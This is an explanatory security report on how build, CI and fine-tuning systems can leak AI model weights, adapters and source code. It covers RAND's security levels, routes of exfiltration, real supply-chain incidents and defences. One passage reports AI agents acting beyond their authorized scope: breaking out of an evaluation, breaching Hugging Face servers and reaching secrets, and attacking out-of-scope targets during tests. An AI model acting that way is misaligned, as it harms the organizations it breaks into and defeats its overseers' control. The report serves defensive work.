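# How build, continuous integration and fine-tuning systems can leak AI model files, and how to prevent it

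## Model files, secure boundaries and build systems

A build system is a set of machines that automatically turn source code into finished software. They fetch the code, run a list of instructions on it and store the result. In a large company, this happens many times an hour. Artificial intelligence (AI) companies use the same kind of machines to convert, test, adapt and package their models. These machines often have access to both valuable files and the internet, and they run code written by people outside the company. Model files can leak if an intruder takes over a machine, an employee misuses it or an administrator sets it up incorrectly.

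### Model artifacts

A model artifact is a file produced in making a model. The most valuable artifact holds the weights, which CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes as billions of numerical parameters, adjusted during training, that represent the model's knowledge. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that the training software saves partway through a run, so that training can resume after a crash. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a larger model behaves. It comes from fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples. The tokenizer splits text into the units that the model processes, and the configuration file records the model's layout. Both are small compared with the weights, but nobody can run the weights without them or a good reconstruction of them.

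A copy of the weights is worth stealing because it contains the result of nearly all the spending on a model. RAND, a US nonprofit research organization, explains in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that a rival who wants to reproduce a leading model's weights needs the training data, the algorithmic improvements and the computing power. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the file needs only the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the structure of the weights, and computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). These figures are for 2023 models, but the gap between the cost of making a model and the cost of running one is so wide that it would remain even if prices changed a good deal.

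Theft also removes the developer's control over how the model is used. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that such safeguards are "effectively meaningless" for open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, because users can bypass them. A thief is in much the same position as those users, since the thief can run the model without the developer's servers and the developer cannot recall the file. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and points to press reports about Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024.

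RAND notes that guarding particular copies of a model has no value once its developer has published it. A company that fine-tunes a published model may still have an adapter to protect.

### How large the files are

The size of a weights file is the number of weights times the bytes used to store each one, commonly two. At two bytes each, a model with 70 billion parameters (the usual word for weights when counting them) takes up 140 gigabytes (GB), and one with a trillion takes up 2 terabytes (TB). RAND assumed sizes in the terabytes for frontier models, those at or beyond the best capabilities of their time, and counted this in the defender's favor because such a large copy is easier to notice or block. The time needed to copy such a file out depends on the transfer rate the defender allows.

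The same model can take up very different amounts of space. Engineers often store weights at lower precision to make a model cheaper to run. At 4 bits (half a byte) per weight, the two models above shrink to 35 GB and 500 GB. A checkpoint meant for resuming training is larger than the finished model because it usually also holds the working values of the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights. Adam, a widely used optimizer, keeps two such values for every weight. At 4 bytes each, they add 560 GB to the 70-billion-parameter model.

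Adapters are a different matter. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a widely used way of making them, works on the matrices of numbers by which each layer of a model multiplies its input. Take a matrix W with d rows and k columns. Ordinary fine-tuning may change all d × k of its numbers. LoRA leaves W as it is and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns:

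W′ = W + BA

Only B and A need training. B has d × r numbers and A has r × k, so the adapter adds r(d + k) numbers for that matrix. The rank r is small. With r = 16 and a matrix W of 8,192 by 8,192, the adapter adds 16 × 16,384 = 262,144 numbers, compared with about 67 million in W. If the developer adapts four such matrices in each of a model's 80 layers, the 320 pairs contain about 84 million numbers. At 2 bytes each, they take up about 168 megabytes (MB).

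The adapter is thus more than 800 times smaller than the 140 GB model, and about the size of many ordinary software packages. An alarm set for transfers of tens of gigabytes would not go off if someone copied the adapter out. The adapter is of little use on its own, because it only works with the model the developer trained it for. But if that model is public, the adapter contains everything the company has added, and the company loses the size advantage that RAND describes.

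### One code change, from upload to registry

A continuous integration (CI) service automatically builds, tests and often publishes software when its code changes. Suppose a developer at an AI company fixes a bug in the library that loads training data and uploads the fix to the repository, which stores the company's source code and its change history. The upload triggers the CI service, which reads the workflow, a file that specifies what to run and when. The workflow is usually in the same repository as the code, so people who can change the code can often change the workflow too.

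The service starts a build job, which is one automatic run of the workflow, and assigns it to a runner, the machine that runs it. Some runners are virtual machines that the CI provider creates for one job and then deletes. Others belong to the company, sit inside its network and are reused for many jobs. Companies tend to use their own runners when a job needs graphics processors or internal data, and jobs that handle models often need both.

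The runner copies the source code and receives secrets, which are the passwords, keys or tokens the job uses to access other systems. Many companies now use short-lived tokens instead of stored passwords. The CI service issues a signed statement of the job's identity, usually using the OpenID Connect (OIDC) standard. The system the job needs to access checks the statement and returns a credential that soon expires.

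Next, the runner downloads the dependencies, the third-party software that the library needs to work. A project that names twenty dependencies may pull in several hundred, since each has dependencies of its own. Some package formats let a package run code during installation, and that code has the same rights as the job. According to RAND, third-party code makes up a very significant part, and often the majority, of most organizations' code.

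The job then compiles the library, tests it and packages the result. It uses one of its secrets to upload the package to a registry, a store from which other machines fetch software. It may attach a signature, which is cryptographic proof that the holder of a key or identity approved exactly these bytes, and provenance, a signed record of which source, builder and instructions produced the file. A training cluster may install the new version within minutes. A colleague may have read the developer's change beforehand, but in most companies nobody reads the code of the several hundred dependencies.

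### The same jobs in model development

Model development depends on the same kind of job, except that the input is often the weights themselves. A conversion job reads a whole model and writes it out in another format or at lower precision, so each run leaves a second complete copy on disk. An evaluation job loads the weights and puts test questions to the model. It commonly downloads the test sets from outside and sends the scores elsewhere, so its owners give it network access in both directions.

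A fine-tuning job reads the original weights and a set of examples, and writes either an adapter or a full set of new weights. When a company offers fine-tuning as a service, customers supply the examples. On some services they also supply the training code, so the host runs outsiders' code alongside a model it may want to keep private. RAND lists five environments in which it thinks models need protection. One includes fine-tuning by researchers and another includes fine-tuning by customers. The other three are the original training, deployment inside the company and deployment on another organization's premises.

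A container build packs a program and all the software it needs into a single image, which any suitable machine can start. The build itself may never touch a model, but the software that answers users' requests often comes in such images, and it must be able to read the weights to run the model. A fault introduced during the build can therefore end up in software that has permission to read the weights.

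### The secure boundary and its attackers

The secure boundary separates the systems that may read model artifacts from those that may not. A company enforces it through network rules, identity checks and physical controls. The boundary can include a rented machine in a distant data center and exclude a researcher's laptop in the company's own office. Outbound traffic, or egress, is data sent from inside the boundary to systems outside it.

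Build systems are hard to confine to a secure boundary because much of their work is moving software and files across it. An admission check determines which software may run in the protected environment. It can use hardware attestation, a signed statement from a processor about which software it is running. A release check determines which files may leave. The platform enforces the admission check and the boundary enforces the release check, so neither depends on the job working as intended.

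Criminals are the most familiar attackers, from hobbyists who try known weaknesses on every machine they can find to syndicates that choose a target and keep attacking it. States have more money, more patience and a stock of unpublished software flaws. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a count of documented cases understates state attacks.

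Insiders need less skill than either, because an employee who is allowed to edit a workflow already controls a machine with secrets and a network connection. RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, and RAND adds that much of that risk comes from honest mistakes.

Since 2026 defenders have also had to deal with unauthorized actions by AI agents, which are models that software equips to do things such as run commands. In July the model-sharing platform Hugging Face disclosed a breach by autonomous agents, and OpenAI later confirmed that they had broken out of one of its internal cybersecurity evaluations, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face production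 servers, and that they also got into OpenAI's own systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations after a misconfiguration left an outside test environment connected to the internet. In September the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had carried out supply-chain attacks on targets outside the scope of its test more often than earlier OpenAI models. The attacks took place in simulations, with GPT-6 Astra's cyber safeguards switched off.

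These agents were already running on machines that a developer or its contractor had given them, which matters more for build systems than what the agents were after. In *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, Dunton quotes AISI's conclusion, from an incident of 28 July, that harm may come from capable agents that go beyond their authorized scope in internal research or privileged-access settings. OpenAI likewise plans its safeguards for Astra around unauthorized action by the model as well as misuse by people. A defender can treat an agent that writes code, edits workflows or starts training jobs for a company as an insider, because it has roughly the same access.

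### RAND's framework for weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights, in nine categories that range from stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-in. RAND drew on published cases and interviews with 32 experts. It included a vector if there was evidence that it had worked against real systems, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several of them vouched for cases that are not public.

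RAND then scored each vector from 1 to 5 for five classes of attacker. Each score is a rough estimate of the chance that a single operation succeeds against an average technology company with only basic defenses. Five security levels correspond to the five classes, and each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. A measure is first included at the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use the vector it guards against.

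| Level | Attackers it should stop | What RAND asks regarding software and suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs; untargeted attacks | A review of a program's reputation before use |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | A review of suppliers' security; secure development standards |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | An inventory of software; suppliers as secure as the company itself; as little outside code as possible in programs that access the weights |
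| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | A strict list of permitted applications; Level 3 of SLSA, a public scheme for grading the security of builds, for all software |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Software only from the company itself or an extremely reliable source |

RAND groups three vectors as supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through its suppliers. The first covers services and equipment that the company uses, including CI infrastructure, code repositories and stores of compiled software. The second covers outside code that the company builds into its own, and the third covers vendors with access to its data. Two of the AI-specific vectors are also relevant here: existing flaws in machine-learning software, and deliberate tampering with the supply of that software or the hardware it runs on.

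Other entries fit build machines closely but don't name them. One is exposed credentials; RAND cites a finding that 5.5 of every 1,000 changes uploaded to the code-hosting service GitHub contain unprotected secrets. Another is misconfiguration; RAND's example is Microsoft, which accidentally exposed 38 TB of confidential data in 2023 through an access token with overly broad permissions. A third is extra, less secure copies, such as the leftover training checkpoints RAND mentions. Conversion jobs routinely produce such copies. Each category can be an independent path to the weights, so strong defenses elsewhere do not make up for a gap in one of them.

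The table also shows where ordinary CI practice differs from the framework. From SL3 upward, RAND wants code that accesses the weights to contain as little external software as possible, and only well-established software. A standard build with several hundred dependencies falls far short of this, so a company that aims for SL3 has to treat jobs that read weights differently from other jobs. RAND presents its levels as benchmarks for calibration, not as a complete standard or a compliance regime. Its experts largely agreed on the first two levels but disagreed deeply on the top two. Some believed that the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was out of reach.

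The report notes one revision, in June 2024, which included an addition to the appendix on attack vectors. The levels are still in use, but the feasibility scores are more dated. RAND warned that the scores reflected feasibility at the time and might change substantially. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has since advised organizations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The advice followed an AISI test in which that model broke into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts, although the designers had planted no route into it. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports the NCSC's caveats that the model ran without its cyber safeguards and that the result does not prove AI can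 reliably compromise any hardened organization or evade a capable security team. Even so, the list of vectors is a safer guide than the scores, because weaker attackers with a strong model may by now be able to use a vector that RAND thought feasible only for states.

### Source code and algorithmic insights

Besides weights, a build machine can hold valuable algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. In July 2026 RAND published a companion study of these insights, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). It illustrates their value with the finding that, across language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. That is a factor of 2^(12/8), or nearly three, per year.

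The study identifies 44 attack vectors, again in nine categories, and defines five insight security levels against the same five classes of attacker. It extends the 2024 framework, whose levels are now called "weight security levels". A company that wants to protect its insights first has to meet a suitable weight security level and then add further measures. It might aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights.

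Insights are harder to contain because they exist in source code, documents, conversations and people's heads, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a few lines of code can convey one. Their main remedy is compartmentalization, which means limiting how many places and people hold a complete insight. CI tends to work against this. A runner typically copies an entire repository for each job, and a company's training code passes through its CI service whether or not any weights do. A runner with no access to a model can therefore still leak how the company makes one, in a file of a few kilobytes that is too small for a limit on transfer size to catch.

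## When a build job becomes a way out

A build job can let model files out of the secure boundary when three conditions hold. First, the job can read the files or holds a secret that opens the store where they are kept. Second, it can send data to systems outside the boundary. Third, an intruder, an insider, an AI agent or a mistake can make it do something its owner did not intend.

A leak requires access to the weights, misuse of the job and an exit through which the weights can be sent. A conversion job that reads a whole model but has no outbound connection can go badly wrong without leaking the file. A test job that runs hostile code with open internet access cannot leak weights it cannot reach. An administrator can check access and exit by examining how the job and its network are set up, and can often remove one of them. Misuse is harder to rule out because jobs install so much unread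 outside code. It is usually safer to assume that a job can go wrong and to remove its access or its exit.

The conditions can be met across different jobs and at different times. A secret that leaks today may give access to the model store next month. A program that a company builds on a machine without models may run the next day on a machine that stores the weights. A reviewer who checks each job separately can therefore approve them all and miss the risk they create together.

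OpenAI's response to the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face addressed all three conditions, although the workloads were research runs, not ordinary CI. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused frontier model runs in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with internet access. When it published its technical report, it announced tighter control over access to weights, restrictions on internet access and more isolated sandboxes (environments that limit what a program can reach). According to SecurityWeek, workloads that execute untrusted or model-generated code must now run in stronger sandboxes.

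### The confused deputy

Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program whose legitimate permissions someone else uses for their own purpose. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident in the late 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a system directory. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file there, so Tymshare's staff gave it permission to write to that directory, which also held the company's billing records. Users could tell the compiler where to put its debugging output, and one of them entered the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

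No user could have overwritten the billing file directly. According to University of Texas lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, the failure occurred when the system checked whether the compiler could write to that file, and the check succeeded. Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who started it and its own license to write in the directory, but no way to specify which it was using for a particular file.

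A build job follows instructions from whoever wrote the latest code change and the code's dependencies, and it holds the secrets the company assigned to the workflow. When the job uploads a file, the receiving system confirms that the credential is valid, but this check cannot distinguish an upload the company planned from one that a stranger's code started.

*Living Off the Pipeline*, from the security company SentinelOne, describes an intruder who used a stolen token for GitLab, a code-hosting and CI service, to create new projects. The victim's own build system then ran the intruder's instructions as authorized work. Build machines routinely download packages, open connections and move files, which is also what an intrusion looks like. SentinelOne concludes that defenders need to know the context, such as who created a job and which secrets it used. The company sells products for this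 kind of monitoring, but the reasoning also follows from Hardy's case.

Hardy tried several fixes. Making the compiler reject certain file names failed because users had good reasons to write to other directories, and the compiler's programmers could not foresee which files would become sensitive. The rules for opening a file grew until they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s. Tymshare then let programs choose which of their two authorities to use, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and give permission to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file and receive another from the user for the debugging output. A user without access to the billing file could not give the compiler a capability for it.

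Short-lived tokens that cover a single file or package bring part of this idea to CI, but they protect less there than in Hardy's example, where the compiler was sound and only its input was harmful. A malicious dependency runs inside the job and can use everything the job holds, which is closer to what Hardy calls the companion problem of Trojan horses. A narrow token can keep a job that converts one model from reaching the company's other models, but hostile code in the job can still read the model being converted, because the job itself has to read it. To protect that model, the defender has to rely on blocking the ways data can leave the job.

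### Four routes

Model files can leave by four routes, which differ in what the job needs and in when the loss occurs.

| Route | What the job needs | What leaves the job | When the model files get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Read access to the files and a connection that can carry them | The files | While the job runs |
| Leaking a secret | A secret that opens the model store | A short string of characters | Later, when someone uses the secret |
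| Altering software | Permission to build software for machines that hold weights | A package that looks normal | Later, from the machine that runs the package |
| Publishing by mistake | Permission to publish, with the files in reach | The files, inside an approved release | When the release becomes public |

Copying the model files is the simplest method, and it requires all three conditions in a single job. Jobs that convert, evaluate or fine-tune models are most at risk. A conversion job already writes a second copy of the model, so an intruder only needs to change where that copy goes. Limits on transfer size help most against copying, except with adapters, which can be small enough to stay under the limit.

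A build job that never handles a model can still expose one by leaking a secret. The cloud security company Wiz looked for leaked secrets at the private AI companies on the Forbes AI 50 list, leaving out the few with no presence on GitHub. Wiz's *Exposure Report* states that 65% of them had leaks that Wiz could verify. As well as current code, its researchers searched old versions, deleted copies of repositories, the logs of past workflows and employees' personal accounts. At one unnamed company, a token in a deleted copy of a repository gave access to about 1,000 private models on Hugging Face. Keys belonging to its employees exposed the training data of many private models.

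The 65% figure covers secrets of every kind, and Wiz does not say how many would have given access to a model store. The case of the 1,000 models is stronger evidence because it shows that a system for storing code can give access to model weights stored elsewhere. One company had a leak despite having no public repositories and only 14 members on GitHub. Almost half of Wiz's warnings to companies did not reach them or got no reply, so some of those secrets may have kept working after Wiz found them.

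Hosting platforms store many such secrets. SC Media's *AI firm Hugging Face discloses leak of secrets on its Spaces platform* reports a suspected 2024 intrusion into secrets that customers had stored for their hosted applications, and mentions an earlier finding of more than 1,600 exposed Hugging Face tokens. TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* reports that an intruder reached secrets stored for evaluation jobs at Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies, and that the company later found the breach had also affected datasets and incomplete models.

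A leaked secret's usefulness to a thief depends on how long it lasts and where it works. If a token expires in ten minutes, the thief has to use it within that time. If the model store also refuses connections from outside the secure boundary, the thief needs access to a system inside it.

A build job can also be used to alter software, and then it needs no access to a model or to a secret that leads to one. The job builds a program with hidden code in it, which the company then installs on a machine that holds weights. SentinelOne describes intruders who broke into a company's own TeamCity server, which manages build jobs, and stayed undetected for more than a year. They set up a harmless-looking job that a trusted build machine ran with the highest system privileges, and the job installed a backdoor in the company's internal systems. SentinelOne does not mention any model files in this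 case, so the case is evidence only for the method.

The altered program still needs a way to send data off the machine where it ends up. Software that answers users' requests already has one, because it has to send the answers out. A signature on the package offers little protection if the same job altered the package and signed it.

### If ordinary CI never touches the weights

At many AI companies, ordinary CI compiles code and runs tests on small stand-in models. The real weights sit in a training cluster, on separate machines with separate permissions, so a runner that checks a bug fix in the data loader cannot read them. An engineer at one of these companies might object that most of this report does not apply there.

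But the training cluster depends on the pipelines that supply its software. In a 2024 account of its research infrastructure, OpenAI wrote that its infrastructure teams use CI pipelines to build and test that infrastructure, and that it had invested in securing the pipelines. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* lists precautions including restricted access to the pipelines and approval by several people for infrastructure changes. Unreleased weights had further protection, including private network links and restrictions on outbound traffic. Securing the pipelines as well as the weights makes sense if someone who controls a pipeline could gain control of the machines it supplies.

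Separating CI from training stops ordinary CI jobs from copying the weights, but conversion, evaluation and fine-tuning jobs can still copy them, because they need the weights and so have to run on the training side.

The route through stored secrets stays open if the CI service holds any credential that the training side accepts. It often does, because companies like to automate the installation of new software on the cluster. A credential that lets a thief install a program on a machine may be as useful as one that lets them read the machine's files, since the program can read those files. A company can close this route by having the cluster fetch approved packages itself, so the CI service needs no credential for the cluster.

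Even strict separation of the two networks does little to stop altered software, because packages must still cross from one to the other, and a harmful package crosses in the same way as a sound one. Requiring approval from several people reduces the risk when they can see the change. They are less likely to notice an alteration made during the build, because the source code they approve looks clean.

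Removing a job's access to weights makes accidental publishing less serious, because the job cannot publish them. It can still publish anything else it reads, which for most CI jobs means the company's source code and any adapter, tokenizer or configuration files stored with it.

The objection is therefore right about copying, partly right about secrets and mistakes, and wrong about altered software. A company could go further and build the cluster's software in a second, stricter system with few outside dependencies. Its ordinary CI would then matter much less, and the second system would need the scrutiny instead.

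### Publication by mistake

A build job can leak model files by mistake. Companies often publish software and models, so the job already has permission to send files to the public. A leak happens when the job includes the wrong files or a link gives access to more than intended. Alarms that look for intruders won't detect this, because nobody has broken in or stolen a password.

On March 30, 2026, Anthropic published version 2.1.88 of Claude Code, a programming tool that uses its Claude models, to npm, a public package registry. Companies that keep their source code private usually publish a compressed version that is hard to read. Their programmers use a separate file, called a source map, to translate the compressed version back into the original when debugging. InfoQ (2026) reports that the package contained a source map, and that the security researcher Chaofan Shou found it the next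 day and announced it on X.

Anthropic confirmed the leak. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, puts it at around 500,000 lines of code in roughly 1,900 files. The company called it "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" and said that no sensitive customer data or credentials were exposed. Nolan reports that the leak exposed the harness, the software around the Claude model that gives it instructions for using other tools and sets limits on its behavior, but not the model's weights. Some of the product's abilities come from the harness, so competitors could learn from it.

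Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, told Nolan that someone seemed to have taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards. Anthropic denied that anyone had bypassed them. If Anthropic is right, the file got through safeguards that were in place, which is more worrying for other companies because stricter staff discipline would not have helped. The remedy would be a better check, such as one that compares each package's contents with a list of what it should contain.

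Anthropic could not take the code back. Copies appeared on GitHub within hours, and DeepLearning.AI's *Inside Claude Code* reports more than 40,000 by the time Anthropic removed the package. A leaked adapter or set of weights would be just as impossible to take back. The leak would also have been too small to notice by its size. At an assumed 40 characters per line, 500,000 lines come to about 20 MB, roughly an eighth of the 168 MB adapter in the earlier example.

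Nolan notes that an early version of Claude Code had already exposed its source in February 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reports that, only days before the 2026 leak, a default setting in Anthropic's content management system had made nearly 3,000 internal files public. They included drafts of an announcement for an unreleased model, but the reports mention no weights. No build job caused that exposure, but as in the npm leak, files became public without anyone deciding to publish them.

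The Microsoft exposure that RAND uses as its example of misconfiguration involved far more data. In July 2020, Microsoft researchers put a link in a public GitHub repository for downloading open-source image recognition models. The link contained a shared access signature (SAS) token, a signed piece of text that gives anyone who has it access to files in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Whoever creates such a token chooses which files it covers, what the holder can do with them and when it expires. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* explains that this token covered the entire storage account, including 38 TB of private data, and let the holder read, change and delete files. It was originally set to expire in October 2021, when someone extended it to October 2051.

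Wiz found the link and reported it on June 22, 2023, and Microsoft disabled the token two days later. The link had been public for almost three years. The private data included backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. Microsoft (2023) confirmed that the link exposed the backups and messages, but said it exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk.

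That assurance is hard to check from outside. The Stack reports that Wiz had scanned only a small portion of the data and had already found credentials for Git, Azure and Docker, all common in build work, as well as keys to other storage accounts. If any of these leaked secrets still worked, they could have led to further losses.

The storage account held model weights, since the link existed to distribute them, but Microsoft had meant to give those models away. Neither company lists unreleased weights among the private files, but the link would have exposed any stored there just as fully. At 2 bytes per weight, 38 TB is enough for 19 models with a trillion parameters each. A limit on traffic leaving Microsoft's offices or build machines would have made no difference, because outsiders would have downloaded the data directly from the cloud service.

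Microsoft regularly rescans all its public repositories for exposed secrets. The scanner had found this link, but the finding was wrongly marked as a false alarm. Wiz also points out that the creator's own computer generates the tokens, so Azure keeps no record of them, and the storage account still looks private to an administrator who inspects it.

Microsoft advises limiting each link to the smallest set of files the recipient needs and having it expire within an hour. Wiz recommends a dedicated storage account for anything a company shares with outsiders. This seems the more reliable measure, because even if someone sets the scope or expiry date incorrectly, the link exposes only files the company had already chosen to share.

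### Open release, imitation and tampered models

A deliberate open release can look technically identical to a leak, since in both cases a job uploads weights to a place where anyone can download them. In a release, however, someone with the authority to publish the weights has decided to do so. According to VentureBeat, the weights of Meta's original Llama model leaked in March 2023, and Meta openly released those of Llama 2 in July. The same article covers a dispute about how much harm open weights do, in which researchers from Stanford and Princeton argued that the evidence of added risk was still limited. Whichever side is right, a company that has decided to keep a model private needs to control its build jobs, and one that publishes its models needs a record of that decision so that its systems can distinguish a release from an accident.

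People can also copy a model's abilities through its public interface by sending it many questions and training their own model on the answers. No model artifact crosses the secure boundary, and the imitation's quality depends on the questions and the money spent on training. In the 2023 statement that VentureBeat quotes, OpenAI said it offered outsiders its most capable models through such an interface to keep the weights under its control. Restrictions on build jobs do not prevent this copying, so the relevant defenses are usage limits and monitoring for suspicious accounts.

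Tampering with models that a company brings in is a separate danger from leaks, because it harms the people who run the altered file. The Microsoft link also allowed tampering: anyone who found it could have replaced the image-recognition models with versions that contained hostile code, since the file format could store executable code as well as numbers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) distinguishes between the two dangers, reporting unauthorized access to internal datasets and credentials but no evidence of tampering with the public models on its platform.

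A tampered model can still cause other models to leak. TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024) describes how the researchers uploaded malicious models to hosting services run by Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP, broke out of the containers meant to separate customers, and reached other customers' private models and data. The services had accepted the uploads as ordinary customer files and run them on shared machines. All three providers have since fixed the flaws.

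## Attacks through continuous integration

Attackers can run their own code in a job that a company trusts by changing a dependency that the job downloads, using a developer's stolen account to edit the workflow, submitting a contribution as an outsider, or altering a program while the build machine compiles it. In the cases below, they mostly took secrets and sometimes source code. The published accounts mention no stolen model weights, but a stolen credential may give an attacker access to a model store.

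### Version labels that can be moved

Most of the recent cases involve GitHub Actions, GitHub's own CI service. Its workflows often include ready-made steps, called actions, that other people publish. A workflow names each action and usually a version, given as a tag. A tag is a label that the action's maintainers attach to one commit (a saved state of the code) and can later move to another. Maintainers move tags to send out fixes without asking every user to edit a workflow. Anyone who gains the maintainers' permissions can also move a tag to hostile code, and every workflow that refers to the tag will run that code the next time it starts. The victim's staff have no change to review, because their own repository stays the same.

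In March 2025 attackers did this to tj-actions/changed-files, an action that lists the files a code change affects. In a guide to weaknesses in GitHub Actions, Robert attributes the attack to a stolen personal access token, a credential that lets a program act as a particular developer. The attackers pointed the action's tags to their own code, which printed secrets into the logs of the jobs that ran it. Anyone can read these logs if the repository is public. Robert puts the impact at more than 23,000 repositories, but this is probably the number that used the action. A repository's secrets were exposed only if its workflow had access to them and ran while the tags pointed to the hostile code. Robert mentions no stolen code or model files.

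The Hacker News reports that attackers used the same weakness against actions-cool/issues-helper in May 2026. They moved every tag to what the security company StepSecurity calls an imposter commit, which existed only in a copy of the project that the attackers controlled and so never went through the project's own review. Its code took credentials from the runner's memory and sent them to an outside server. The attackers also moved 15 tags of a second action from the same publisher. Only workflows that identified the action by its full commit hash escaped, because the hash is computed from the commit's contents and nobody can move it to different code. The Hacker News doesn't give the number of victims or mention any losses other than credentials.

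### From Trivy to LiteLLM

The most damaging of these tag attacks began with Trivy, an Aqua Security tool that scans software for known flaws and that many projects run in their build jobs. On March 19, 2026, the hacking group TeamPCP moved Trivy's version tags to code that sent out the runners' secrets, according to HackerNoon's (2026) timeline. Four days later, the group took over all 35 tags of the actions for another scanner, Checkmarx's KICS.

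One of the projects that ran Trivy was LiteLLM, an open-source library that lets a program send requests to many companies' language models through a single interface. LiteLLM's workflow did not specify a fixed version of Trivy, so it ran the hostile version. The job had access to the token that LiteLLM's maintainers use to publish releases to PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. According to HackerNoon, the hostile code took this token, and TeamPCP used it to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM at 10:39 UTC on March 24. PyPI quarantined them at about 11:25.

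ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* reports that the security company Endor Labs found malicious code in LiteLLM's PyPI packages but not in the project's GitHub repository. The attackers therefore did not have to change LiteLLM's source code, and a developer who read that source before installing the package would not have seen the malicious code.

HackerNoon presents the link between Trivy and LiteLLM as fact, and its author also recommends a rival product. Experts quoted by ITPro say more cautiously that the LiteLLM attack "appears" to have followed from the Trivy breach. The dates and the attackers' methods support the link. HackerNoon adds that LiteLLM's maintainers had not replaced their CI credentials in the five days after Aqua's disclosure. If the attackers did get the token through Trivy, replacing it during those days would have stopped them from using it against LiteLLM.

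LiteLLM is downloaded more than 95 million times a month, according to ITPro. At an even rate, that is roughly 100,000 downloads in the 46 minutes before the quarantine. Many of those would have been older versions or repeat downloads by the same machines, so the number of infected machines was probably much lower. But a machine could receive LiteLLM without its owner asking for it. The researcher who discovered the attack did so after a plug-in for his code editor installed the package. One of the two malicious versions ran its hidden code whenever any Python program started on the machine, even if that program didn't use LiteLLM.

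The malware collected passwords, cloud tokens, remote-login keys and cryptocurrency wallets. It also looked for keys to language-model services, which LiteLLM handles by design. Such a key lets a thief use a model at the owner's expense but not copy its weights. The danger to weights came from a later stage that targeted Kubernetes, software that distributes containers across a cluster of machines. Where it could, the malware started highly privileged containers on every machine in the cluster. AI companies commonly train and run models on Kubernetes, and a container with such privileges can usually read its machine's disks. The LiteLLM attack is therefore evidence that a poisoned package could have reached weights, although HackerNoon and ITPro list only credentials and wallets as stolen.

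In the autumn, attackers were still using some of the credentials taken in March. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gheist Attackers Stumble in Attempt to Abuse GitHub Tokens* reports that Wiz had tracked a campaign since September 15 and identified the Trivy attack as one source of the tokens used in it.

### OpenAI's exposure to Axios and TanStack

On March 31, 2026, a week after the LiteLLM attack, attackers compromised Axios, a widely used library for sending web requests. A GitHub Actions workflow that OpenAI uses to sign its macOS apps then downloaded and ran the malicious version. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), the workflow had access to a signing certificate and to the notarization material needed to submit an app for Apple's automated security check. Someone who stole both could have made a fake ChatGPT app look genuine.

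OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably failed to take the certificate, partly because of when the malware ran and when the job received the certificate. The company replaced the certificate anyway. OpenAI said the root cause was a misconfigured workflow, which referred to an action by a movable tag instead of a commit hash and set no minimum age for new packages. With a minimum age, a job ignores a new version until it has been public for some time, during which others may discover that it is malicious.

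On May 13 OpenAI disclosed a second case, involving TanStack, a set of libraries for building web applications. TechRadar's *OpenAI confirms security breach in TanStack supply chain attack* reports that TeamPCP had compromised 84 versions of TanStack's packages. According to the software-verification company Runtime Verification, the attackers exploited a misconfiguration in TanStack's CI service, so the malware was released under TanStack's own trusted identity.

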